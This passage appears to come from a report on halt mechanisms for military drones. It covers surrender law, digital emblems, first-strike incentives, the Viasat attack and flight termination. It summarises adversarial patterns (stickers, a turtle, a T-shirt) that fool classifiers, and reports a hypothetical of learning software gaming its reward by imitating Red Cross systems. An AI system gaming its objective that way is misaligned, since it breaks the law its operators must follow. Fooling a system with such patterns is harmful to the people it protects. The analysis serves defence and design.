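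A second supplier can help sooner. OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat, already serves some Ukrainian users, although its terminals are bulkier and less suitable for small drones. Kuragina considers a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones the most realistic option for Ukraine. The suppliers should be in different countries, because one government could order all of its companies to stop at once. The extra equipment may also be cheap compared with the losses it prevents. At an illustrative $500 per radio, fitting 2,000 drones with a second radio would cost $1 million, roughly what one Ukrainian unit lost in the first night of the cap.

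Drones that fly without the satellite link still need the small halt-only receiver, on a radio link that the owner controls.

Local copies work for maps, software and AI models, but not for a satellite connection. The owner keeps everything needed to operate on its own computers, including the activation servers, and tests the system with the outside connection unplugged. The owner also has to check both the software and the contract for expiry dates, because a licence that must renew itself online every thirty days would leave the system dependent on an outside connection. A copied map may remain useful for a year, but software that recognises enemy vehicles could be out of date within weeks of the enemy changing their appearance. The owner therefore needs people who can update the copy themselves, and the legal right and technical access to do so.

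## Handling false surrender and misused protective emblems

Under the law of war, an attacker must spare people who surrender and medical units, which usually display a red cross. Raised hands, a white flag and the red cross therefore work as halt signals that anyone can send without a key, a transmitter or a supplier's help. An enemy can fake these signals to stop an autonomous weapon that obeys them, but a weapon that ignores them will kill people whom the law protects.

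### The three articles

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Article 41 forbids attacking a person who is out of combat, if the attacker recognises this or should recognise it in the circumstances. It covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot resist because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. This duty may apply to the owner of a drone that accepts a surrender far behind the front, where evacuating the prisoner may be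 impossible.

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". The treaty's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. Camouflage, decoys and other ruses remain lawful. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture.

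Article 38 applies even if nobody comes to harm. It forbids improper use of the red cross and its equivalents, and of other signs that the treaties provide for. It also forbids armies to "misuse deliberately" other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce, and to use the United Nations emblem without permission. (A white flag strictly asks for talks, but soldiers also use it to surrender.)

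### When the flag deceives only a machine

Suppose that a soldier waves a white flag at an autonomous drone, the drone flies on, and the soldier does nothing more. The soldier has not breached article 37, because nobody has died, suffered injury or fallen into enemy hands. Misusing the flag on purpose still breaches article 38. Small changes to the case alter the result:

| What the sender does | Article 37 | Article 38 |
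|---|---|---|
| Waves a white flag falsely, and the drone flies on | No breach | Breach |
| Raises empty hands instead, with the same result | No breach | Unclear, since a gesture may not count as a protective sign |
| Waves the flag, then shoots down the drone | No breach, since a drone is not a person | Breach |
| Waves the flag, then kills soldiers who come to accept the surrender | Breach | Breach |
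| Stops the drones with the flag, then kills soldiers whom the drones were covering | Disputed | Breach |
| Paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry, and the drone spares it | No breach | Breach |

The dispute in the fifth case is about who trusted the flag. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) reports that some lawyers think perfidy covers only deceit that affects humans. A drone cannot trust a flag, and the soldiers using it may never have seen the flag. But people programmed the drone to honour white flags because they expected the enemy to use them honestly, and whoever displayed the flag exploited that expectation.

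The broader reading fits the purpose of article 37 better. Under the narrow reading, an army that programmed its drones to accept surrender would give its enemy a lawful way to kill its soldiers, so it would have a strong reason to remove that function.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that machines could recognise surrender at all reliably. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, reasoned roughly as follows:

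1. It is wrong to attack people who have clearly signalled that they surrender.
2. A weapon must therefore perceive what people are doing as well as what they are. Picking out a soldier is much easier than seeing that the soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands.
3. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to recognise an intention behind them.
4. Enemies sometimes feign surrender, so the weapon must also tell sincere intentions from false ones.
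5. Machines will probably find this difficult for several decades.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is ethically doubtful in many roles where people may try to surrender. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle do whatever people do, including recognize surrender.

The second premise is now the most outdated. In 2015, the best computer vision still could not recognise objects from a moving platform in natural light. Since about 2017, software has been able to locate several people's joints in live video, which makes raised arms easy to detect, and general AI models can now describe a whole scene. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics like Sparrow by calling modern autonomous weapons an impressive feat of design, despite "very real limitations". But a person with raised arms in clear daylight is an easy case,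 and armed forces publish little about how well their weapons work in smoke or darkness, or detect surrender by a wounded soldier who can lift only one arm.

The fourth premise requires more than article 41 does. Article 41 protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and then does nothing hostile. Both conditions concern behaviour, so a weapon could apply them without judging whether the surrender is sincere. It could hold fire on anyone who clearly signals surrender, and attack again if that person picks up a rifle.

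As Sparrow foresaw, soldiers could easily fool such a weapon by signalling surrender whenever it came near and resuming fighting after it left. Suppose that drones observe 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are really surrendering, and that the software recognises 95% of surrender gestures and mistakes 2% of other behaviour for surrender.

| | Surrendering soldiers spared | Fighters spared | Share of signals that are genuine |
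|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody imitates | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 300 fighters imitate | 19 | 299 | 6% |
| 300 fighters imitate, perfect software | 20 | 300 | 6% |

Perfect recognition barely changes the last column, because a false surrender looks like a real one. A commander could often ignore a halt order that was only 6% likely to be genuine, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to surrender, because article 41 protects each of the 20 individually. Sparrow accepted that soldiers may attack when they can reasonably conclude that a surrender is false, but the drone would have to identify a false surrender from a gesture that looks the same either way.

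A designer can instead limit what the signal stops. The signal should make a drone hold fire on the people who give it, report them and look for another target. Then 300 false surrenders delay the attacker and let some fighters escape, but they cannot turn back all 250 drones. The drone should also transmit or store pictures because, as Sparrow noted, nobody can punish a false surrender that only a machine witnessed.

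How accurate the software must be is partly a moral question. Sparrow offered three possible standards: what soldiers achieve in practice, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Software that kills one in 20 surrendering soldiers might meet the first standard but would fail the last.

### Avoiding the need to recognise surrender

Sparrow also considered ways to avoid the problem. A person could approve every attack, but that fails when the enemy jams the link or the fighting moves too fast. Or the weapon could attack only troops who are firing, but those troops would then stop firing whenever it came within range. Holding fire is lawful, so the enemy could halt the weapon without deception.

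Another idea was a radio beacon that soldiers would switch on to surrender. Regular armies might fit beacons to tanks and ships, but militias probably would not. A soldier who had lost their beacon could not surrender to a machine that recognised nothing else. A beacon would also act as an unauthenticated halt order, because everyone must be able to send it.

Sparrow thought the most promising option was to confine the weapons to places where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises. A tank crew that surrenders usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Confining the weapons in this way would still exclude most attacks on infantry, who are a common target of small drones.

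The need for recognition also depends on how long the weapon acts alone and how freely it chooses targets. Sparrow compared a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may run for forty minutes towards a ship that surrenders in the meantime. The crew that fired it had checked the target first, so the result would be a tragedy but not a crime. On a "long leash", a weapon might search a wide area for months and attack ships that no person had assessed. Sparrow remained undecided about such weapons. A drone is on a tight leash when its pilot chooses a soldier seconds before impact, but a munition that finds its own targets over several hours is not.

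Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not protected, so the person who launches a weapon cannot simply leave that check to its software. The British non-profit Article 36 restates this duty in *Targeting people* (2019).

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines, though in the best-known cases people were watching through the cameras. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier alone in a trench pleaded through gestures with the operators of a Ukrainian drone. They dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to Ukrainian lines, the Wall Street Journal reported.

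In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The brigade said a robot carrying explosives blew up part of a Russian dugout. As a second robot approached, the soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian troops.

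The soldiers improvised in both cases, which supports Sparrow's premise about context. Software that looked only for raised hands or a white flag might have missed the pleading and the cardboard. A drone cannot complete a surrender by itself. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a study from a Geneva security-governance centre, separates the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion. A camera can detect the attempt, but somebody has to guide the prisoners and take custody of them.

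Even a sincere surrender may be temporary if nobody can take the surrendering soldiers into custody. Sparrow thought that soldiers who surrendered to a machine with no troops nearby would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. This would not be perfidy, because they did not intend a betrayal when they signalled their surrender. But he warned that each side might then come to treat every surrender to a machine as false.

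Ukraine has reduced the uncertainty by arranging some surrenders in advance. Since 2022, its "I Want to Live" project has let Russian soldiers contact Ukrainian officials before they surrender, and the Ukrainian military has published instructions for following a drone. An agreed time and place gives the operators evidence of surrender beyond the soldier's gesture.

When one person fires, a drone should not cancel a whole group's surrender, because those shots do not by themselves end the protection of others who take no part. The same problem arose with human captors in Makiivka in November 2022. A group of Russian soldiers had come out of a house and lain down when another man emerged and opened fire. Later footage showed the men on the ground dead. Ukraine accused the Russians of feigning surrender, and Russia accused Ukraine of executing prisoners.

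### Patterns that fool the camera

An enemy can also exploit errors that image-recognition systems make but no human observer would. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their target classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The same year, Anish Athalye and colleagues reported that a classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle with a specially designed surface for a rifle in 82% of their photographs. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues printed a T-shirt that hid its wearer from a person detector 57% of the time in physical tests.

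These rates probably overstate the danger from an enemy who knows nothing about the weapon's software, since the researchers designed the patterns against particular systems they could study. Those systems are also old now. But an enemy who captures a drone may be able to study its software in the same way.

To cause a false halt, the pattern has to make the drone report something protected, such as an ambulance. Painting a red cross would be simpler, but it clearly breaches article 38. A pattern that only software mistakes for a red cross is harder to classify, because a person looking at it would not see the emblem. The T-shirt, by contrast, is ordinary camouflage and therefore lawful.

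"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. A faction that wanted a massacre could similarly put a pattern on a real ambulance so that a drone labels it a missile launcher and fails to halt. Designers can make this harder by requiring several views and an infrared image to agree, and by loading the positions of known hospitals before take-off. The hospital list should override the camera when the two conflict, even though an enemy may then hide weapons beside a hospital.

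### Software that learns to misuse an emblem

An army may also breach article 38 without any person deciding to do so. In the Lieber Institute's analysis, Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software that defends military networks and learns by trial and error. Its designers reward it for reducing successful attacks. It learns from past data that intruders attack the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) less often than other targets. It can create decoys that resemble other organisations' systems, so it disguises the army's network as the ICRC's.

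Kwik and Wiese present this as feasible but report no case of it happening. Their reasoning applies equally to software that controls physical decoys, if the software can display signs and receives a reward whenever an enemy drone turns away.

Some argue that the operators' ignorance would not excuse misusing a protective sign, because the ban is absolute. That is right for the red cross but less certain for the flag of truce, which article 38 protects only against deliberate misuse. Disguising a network as a civilian one would probably be lawful if it served only for defence. Lawyers disagree about whether imitating the enemy's own network is lawful.

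Kwik and Wiese suggest training the software with explicit limits on the names, signs and internet addresses it may imitate. They acknowledge that combining such limits with learning by trial and error is technically difficult. A separate filter that blocks prohibited signs, whatever the software has learned, would be easier to test.

### A protective sign that an enemy can check

Kwik and Wiese also want protected organisations to adopt signs that software cannot easily imitate. The ICRC is developing one for hospital and humanitarian computer systems, which cannot display a painted cross. This digital emblem shows attackers that the law protects a system, but does not stop them from attacking it. ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse* (2026) stresses that it is not a cybersecurity tool, just as painted emblems do not physically shield what they mark.

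Attackers will check for a digital emblem only if checking is safe. If the owner of a system could detect the check, the check would warn the owner of an attack, and an army could install the emblem on its own servers as an alarm. Reading the emblem must therefore not reveal the reader's interest, just as a soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without revealing theirs. *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2024) calls this requirement "covert inspection".

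Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich designed the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) to meet this requirement. It works in four steps:

1. An authority, such as a state, checks a medical organisation and signs an endorsement of its public key.
2. The organisation signs an emblem that lists the protected internet addresses and an expiry date. An example in Linker (2026), *ADEM Core Specification*, lasts about 31 days.
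3. The protected system sends the emblem to its visitors without waiting for them to ask.
4. An attacker's software receives it like any other visitor, checks the signatures, and looks for an endorsement from an authority that its own side trusts.

The two sides do not have to trust each other or a common authority, because each can rely on its own endorsement. Linker and Basin (2021) imagine two warring countries that separately endorse the same hospital. An army could sign an emblem for its command post, but could not get the enemy to endorse it. Organisations must also record their main keys in public logs, which makes it harder for them to deny responsibility for a misused emblem.

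*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) warns that someone could copy a valid emblem file to an unauthorised device, or route military traffic through a protected one. The paper proposes that each device generate fresh proof of its status. Computers that serve both medical and military purposes cannot use the emblem.

Covert inspection also makes violations harder to prove. A hospital may be able to show that its emblem was available during an attack, but not that the attacker read it, because the design hides inspections. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Emblems* that the attacker could keep a record of the check without revealing it. However, an attacker who ignored the emblem has little reason to produce that record.

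The digital emblem is not yet in force. Its supporters won a resolution at the Red Cross movement's 2024 conference, and a NATO exercise tested the prototype in 2025. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), the ICRC presented the prototype on 9 July 2026 and began a multi-year testing phase. States must also amend the protocol's technical annex or negotiate a new treaty. The internet standards body IETF has adopted a draft list of requirements but not ADEM itself, and the International Telecommunication Union has scheduled its own technical report for January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

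ADEM marks network addresses, so it does not help a drone recognize an ambulance. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) explores a sign that autonomous weapons could read. If an ambulance broadcast a signed emblem by radio, a drone could check it without transmitting, but an enemy could record the broadcast and repeat it from a tank. Including a fixed position in the emblem would prevent this for a hospital, if the drone knew its own position, but not for a moving ambulance.

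The 2023 paper also warns that a drone may spare a target without its operators finding out, which lets misuse continue unnoticed. As soon as it has a link, the drone should therefore send its operators a picture and the position of every target it spared because of an emblem.

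## Judging whether a halt mechanism invites a first strike

An enemy who could halt a whole drone force for an hour might start a war in order to use that hour. Strategic Air Command had a similar worry about destruct codes on its missiles. The argument has four steps:

1. The enemy can trigger a halt, for example with a forged order or a hidden way into the software.
2. The halt stops much of the force, but only for a short time.
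3. The method stops working once the force's owner discovers it.
4. The enemy therefore gains most by using the method early and attacking at the same moment.

If all this is right, the halt mechanism gives the enemy a reason to attack first. It may also give its owner a reason to do so, because an owner who suspects that the enemy has a way to exploit the mechanism won't want to wait for the enemy to use it.

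### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of mutual suspicion in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that nobody fired, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), the two fears don't intensify each other if both people calculate coolly and know how likely the other is to shoot for reasons of his own. Either that likelihood is already high enough to make one of them fire in self-defence, or both can see that it isn't and that they have nothing more to fear.

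The spiral returns when the decision depends on a warning system that makes mistakes. The system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A side that becomes more afraid of surprise will demand less evidence before it fires back, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and may demand less evidence too.

Remote halts add a new kind of false alarm. If 250 drones land at once, the cause may be a faulty update or the start of an attack. A commander who assumes it is an attack may launch every aircraft that can still fly.

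### What a short halt is worth

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War how much numbers matter when every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Under his square law, if both sides' units are equally good, the winner's survivors equal the square root of the difference between the squares of the two forces. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 drones attack an equal force after disabling 60% of it:

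√(1,000² − 400²) ≈ 917

The attacker loses only 83 drones. In an even fight, the two forces would have destroyed each other.

The halt doesn't have to last long. If each drone destroys an average of one opponent an hour, the attackers need about 25 minutes to destroy the 400 that can still fight. The table shows what happens if the other 600 then rejoin the battle.

| Time for which 600 drones are disabled | Attackers left at the end |
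|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 441 |
| 25 minutes | 693 |
| The whole battle | 917 |

A 25-minute halt would gain the enemy almost nothing unless it attacked during the halt, since all 1,000 drones would be ready to fight again afterwards. This supports the claim that an enemy would combine a halt with an attack.

The square law probably exaggerates the gain for small attack drones, most of which fly only once. If each drone destroys one opponent and is lost doing so, the calculation is simple subtraction. The attacker has 600 drones left if the disabled ones stay out of the battle, and none if they return. The attacker then benefits from a short halt only by destroying the disabled drones before they recover, or by using the time to hit something else.

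### How long a secret method lasts

An update, a new radio or an alert technician can close a backdoor in a drone's software at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that the backdoor has a 2% chance of being closed each day. It stays open for *n* days with probability 0.98ⁿ, which falls to a half after about 34 days and to 16% after 90. A week of negotiations would reduce the backdoor's value to the enemy by 13%.

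An attacker who uses the access usually loses it sooner. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) gives the example of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

A government that has already decided to attack therefore has a reason to hurry. One that doesn't want a war loses little if the access lapses, and one that finds new access every month has less need to hurry. Some methods also keep working after the defender discovers them. A jammer works as well on the second day as on the first, and an owner who finds a trojan in a chip may need months to replace it.

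### When attacking first looks cheaper

Suppose, again for illustration, that a side would lose 40 units by attacking first, 100 by being attacked first, and nothing if there were peace. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. Attacking first has the smaller expected loss when 100*p* is more than 40, so the threshold is *p* = 0.4.

Schelling compared the losses from two mistakes, much as a commander does with a doubtful halt order. Here, attacking needlessly causes a loss of 40 and wrongly waiting causes an extra loss of 60, so attacking first has the lower expected loss when the probability of an enemy attack is above 0.4. If disabling the enemy's drones halves the loss from attacking first, the figures become 20 and 80, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

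The threshold depends on what else the side believes:

| What the side believes | Cost of attacking first | Cost of being attacked first | Attacks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can disable the other | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| It can disable the enemy, but only in a surprise attack | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| It can disable the enemy at any time | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| The enemy can disable it | 40 | 150 | 0.27 |

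A side that could halt the enemy's drones at any time could also halt them in the middle of an enemy attack, so it can wait rather than strike first. Schelling similarly observed in a footnote that a known chance that the burglar's ammunition is wet would make shooting less likely. But the defender has to notice the attack in time, and the method has to still work that day. Secret access that decays by 2% a day is much more useful to an attacker, because the attacker chooses when to use it.

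In the last row, the side attacks at a lower threshold because it suspects, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy has a method.

In quiet times, if each side puts the chance of an attack at 5%, neither side attacks in any row of the table. A weak halt mechanism is dangerous mainly in a crisis, when fears have already raised *p* to between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Hidden access and nuclear crises

Gartzke and Lindsay describe a different route to war, in which neither side is afraid enough to back down. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows roughly what the other can do. A government can display its missiles without making them less deadly, but it cannot reveal that it has broken into an enemy's launch system, because the enemy would then repair the system. In a crisis, the intruder sees no need to give way, and neither does the victim, which believes its missiles work. The two governments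 may therefore fight, even though they would have reached a bargain if both had known the facts.

The outcome is less predictable if the victim discovers the intrusion. A victim that can't remove it may give way, or may fire its missiles while some still work. If the victim does remove it, the old balance returns, but the victim has learned that the other side was preparing to disarm it. A false alarm can have similar effects. Gartzke and Lindsay thought the most dangerous case was a crisis between a strong and a weak nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea. They judged the overall increase in the risk of nuclear war to be slight, but still serious because of the damage such a war would do.

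Gartzke and Lindsay's historical example is CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It allegedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false commands to aircraft and submarines. They infer that the United States could have used these methods only once, because Soviet forces would soon have recovered and expected an attack. The details are sketchy, but the inference closely matches the argument about drones.

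The bargaining problem is probably less new for drone forces than for nuclear ones, because armies already hide how many drones they have and how well the software works, so their enemies often misjudge them. The problem matters most for a small country that relies on its drones to deter a larger neighbour.

An attack on a drone force's communications can also have nuclear consequences. Acton (2018) warns in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten satellites and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton adds that the victim may mistake an attack on them for preparation for a nuclear one. It may also fear losing its ability to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and escalate before that happens. A designer can reduce this danger by keeping drone halt orders off any satellite that carries nuclear orders.

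Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, object to "left-of-launch" attacks, which aim to disable missiles before an enemy can fire them. Reports had credited the United States with such attacks on Iranian and North Korean missiles. Lewis and Unal thought it hardly mattered whether the attacks had worked, since a government that believes such attacks work loses confidence in its own missiles. In a conflict, that government may decide to fire its missiles before an enemy can disable them.

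This is plausible, but Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a government that doubts its missiles might instead become more cautious. The evidence doesn't settle which reaction is more likely. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which used wargames to study the question, notes that earlier research largely agreed about the danger but couldn't establish how cyber attacks lead to instability.

### The Viasat attack

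Russia's attack on a satellite internet network on 24 February 2022, the day it invaded Ukraine, is the clearest case of a disabling attack timed to an invasion. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, described the attack in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

1. The attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems.
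2. At 3:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay online.
3. The attackers also sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.
4. From about 4:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes.

Most of this network's active modems in Ukraine went offline, along with tens of thousands elsewhere. In Germany, the attack affected 5,800 wind turbines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). The turbines kept turning, but their operators could no longer reach them remotely.

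Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but many customers waited much longer to get back online, contrary to the claim that such attacks have only short effects. Some modems recovered through an update, and by 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The effects of a forged halt order could last as long if it made drones erase data they need to fly, so designers should keep commands that erase data off the halt channel.

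The military effect is disputed. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reported that government contracts showed Ukrainian military and police units had used the network. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the army had used satellites only as a backup. Its land lines kept working, so commanders could still coordinate their forces.

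Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Ukraine also had a reason to play down its losses. In *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack had worsened front-line communications. He found that Russia's destructive cyber attacks became fewer and weaker within weeks and concluded that such attacks suit an opening strike better than a long war.

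The Viasat attack therefore supports the claim that an attacker will use secret access early and together with an invasion, but it doesn't show that the access made Russia more willing to invade. Russia had been massing troops since the spring of 2021, according to *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Russia would very probably have invaded without the access.

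### Disabling attacks in 2025 and 2026

Israel opened its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 with small explosive drones that commandos had reportedly hidden in the country months earlier. The drones struck radars and communications sites, and more than 200 aircraft followed within minutes, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. Iran had announced two days before the attack that it had plans for an "immediate counterstrike", but its reply of more than 100 drones came about six hours after the first strikes. The Institute for the Study of War thought Iran had probably held back its ballistic missiles because Israel had disabled many of the launchers (*Iran Update Special Edition*, 2025). Israel used explosives rather than a halt order, but the case shows how much an attacker can gain from a few hours in which the enemy cannot respond.

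Later that month, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. American officials told The Record that a cyber attack had helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, 2026). The operators attacked a device on a connected network, which was easier than breaking into the fortified sites. The officials were anonymous and would not identify the device, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the attack made.

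The evidence is weaker for the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. American officials credited cyber operations with cutting the capital's power and disrupting radar and handheld radios. But *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that American forces also used jamming and bombs that short-circuit power lines, and that the grid had been failing for years. How much cyber attacks contributed is unknown.

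On 28 February 2026, American space and cyber forces opened a much larger attack on Iran, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these forces had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively" (Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran*, 2026). Iran still struck back at several countries. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, argues that the cyber advantage lasted only a few hours. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down its own internet, as it also does during protests, which may have cut off some of the intruders' access.

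In all these operations, the attacker was much stronger and had other reasons to attack. The operations are good evidence that states now pair disabling attacks with the first strike, but they provide little evidence about whether the ability to disable an enemy leads an undecided government to start a war. The cyber researcher Erica Lonergan warned in The Record against generalising from Iran and Venezuela to an adversary like China.

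### Why an attacker might hold back

An attacker can test a bomb on a range, but can't test a halt on the enemy's whole force without revealing the method. Trying it on a few captured drones helps only if the rest run the same software. RUSI notes that bombing offers more certainty than cyber attack, and that using secret access can destroy a valuable source of intelligence. CSIS expects commanders to launch fewer cyber attacks on command systems than many people predict, because the effects are uncertain.

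Uncertainty about whether the method will work can remove the whole incentive it adds to attack first. Suppose it works half the time, and a failed attempt alerts the enemy and raises the attacker's loss from 40 to 60. The loss is 20 when the method works, so the average is 40 and the threshold returns to 0.4, the same as without the method.

Spare channels also reduce the gain from a surprise attack, as Ukraine's land lines may have done in 2022. If a second channel lets headquarters restore 400 of the 600 disabled drones before the battle, the attacker's losses under the square law rise from 83 drones to 400. The attacker would still win, so it would still have some reason to attack.

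Planners may be growing less cautious. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of U.S. Cyber Command, told senators in early 2026 that the military now treated cyber capabilities like physical weapons. A designer shouldn't count on an enemy being reluctant to use a method that has never been tested in battle.

### Removing the halt or delegating the attack

A force that fears a false halt may remove its halt mechanism or let local commanders attack without further orders. Either change makes disabling its headquarters less useful to the enemy. In the example, the enemy's threshold might rise from 0.2 back to 0.4. But the government may then be unable to stop its own force.

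Iran gave an example in 2026. Since about 2009, its Revolutionary Guards have had a separate command in each of the 31 provinces so that units can fight on if they lose contact with Tehran, according to RFE/RL. The day after the American and Israeli attack began, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was asked about a strike on Oman, an intermediary in recent nuclear talks. He said "What happened in Oman was not our choice" and that some units had become isolated and were following general instructions issued in advance (Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says*, 2026).

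Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown an attack on a mediator, so his statement does not prove that Tehran had lost control. If the statement is true, cutting Iran's communications contributed to its forces' failure to halt and harmed a country that was not fighting. An attacker should be cautious about destroying the channel an enemy government could use to order its forces to stop.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article in an American air force magazine, Schelling recommended forces that can survive an attack as a safer alternative to delegation, because a country that has them need not fire at the first alarm. For a drone force, that means dispersing the drones, mixing their suppliers, and dividing them into groups so that no single key can halt them all.

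The owner can also limit how long a false halt lasts. During an offensive, a halt might lapse after ten minutes unless headquarters renews it. In the earlier example, this would leave the attacker with 441 drones instead of 917. Renewals need a different key from the halt itself, because an enemy who had stolen the halt key could otherwise renew the halt too. The owner should switch this feature off on the evening of a ceasefire, because otherwise jamming the renewals would restart the attack.

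### Agreeing not to use the switch

A treaty could ban states from interfering with each other's halt mechanisms. Gartzke and Lindsay doubted that a similar ban for nuclear command systems would work, because a promise not to use methods that depend on deception is hard to monitor or enforce. A government could sign the treaty, keep its secret access to a rival's system and deny having it.

An attacking force is much easier to see than secret access to a halt mechanism. A halt helps an attacker mainly when the attack follows at once, so two rivals could agree to keep their attack drones well back from the border. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 25 minutes to cover 75 km. An attacker could still delay the halt until its drones arrived, but the defender would have up to 25 minutes to detect them and launch its own. The agreement would offer little protection against drones that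 commandos had already hidden across the border, as Israel's commandos did.

Such limits can benefit the side that accepts them. Schelling showed that if a nervous enemy might attack because it fears a surprise attack, a country can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch one, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

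A government could help a rival secure its drones' halt mechanism by publishing a sound design for authenticating halt orders, or by telling the rival about a flaw in a radio that both forces use. The government would give up a possible weapon, but its rival would have less reason to attack early in a crisis and less reason to build drones that nobody can call back.

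## Testing a halt mechanism and recovering from a false halt

Before anyone relies on a halt mechanism, its owner needs evidence that it works. Rocket ranges have long gathered such evidence because they routinely put a remote halt on the vehicles they launch.

### How a rocket range stops a vehicle

The command-destruct mechanism on American test missiles, which a safety officer sets off by radio, is one kind of flight termination system. Other systems use no explosives and instead cut the engines or set the control surfaces so that the vehicle cannot glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, June 2025), which American ranges share, requires the vehicle to receive an "arm" command before it accepts a "terminate" command. It also requires that no single failure can block the system.

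Older receivers respond to a few tones in a fixed order, which gives little protection against a signal meant for another vehicle. On 29 March 1999 such a signal destroyed a $45 million Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. According to Flight International, a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was testing a termination transmitter for flights planned the following month. The drone was flying from Edwards in California, and the rules required teams to coordinate frequencies only with others in the same training area. Norris reported the manufacturer's explanation that the signal came from more than 250 km away and reached the drone because it was flying so high. The drone could not distinguish the two teams' signals. According to Time, it shut down its engine, erased classified data and dived into the desert.

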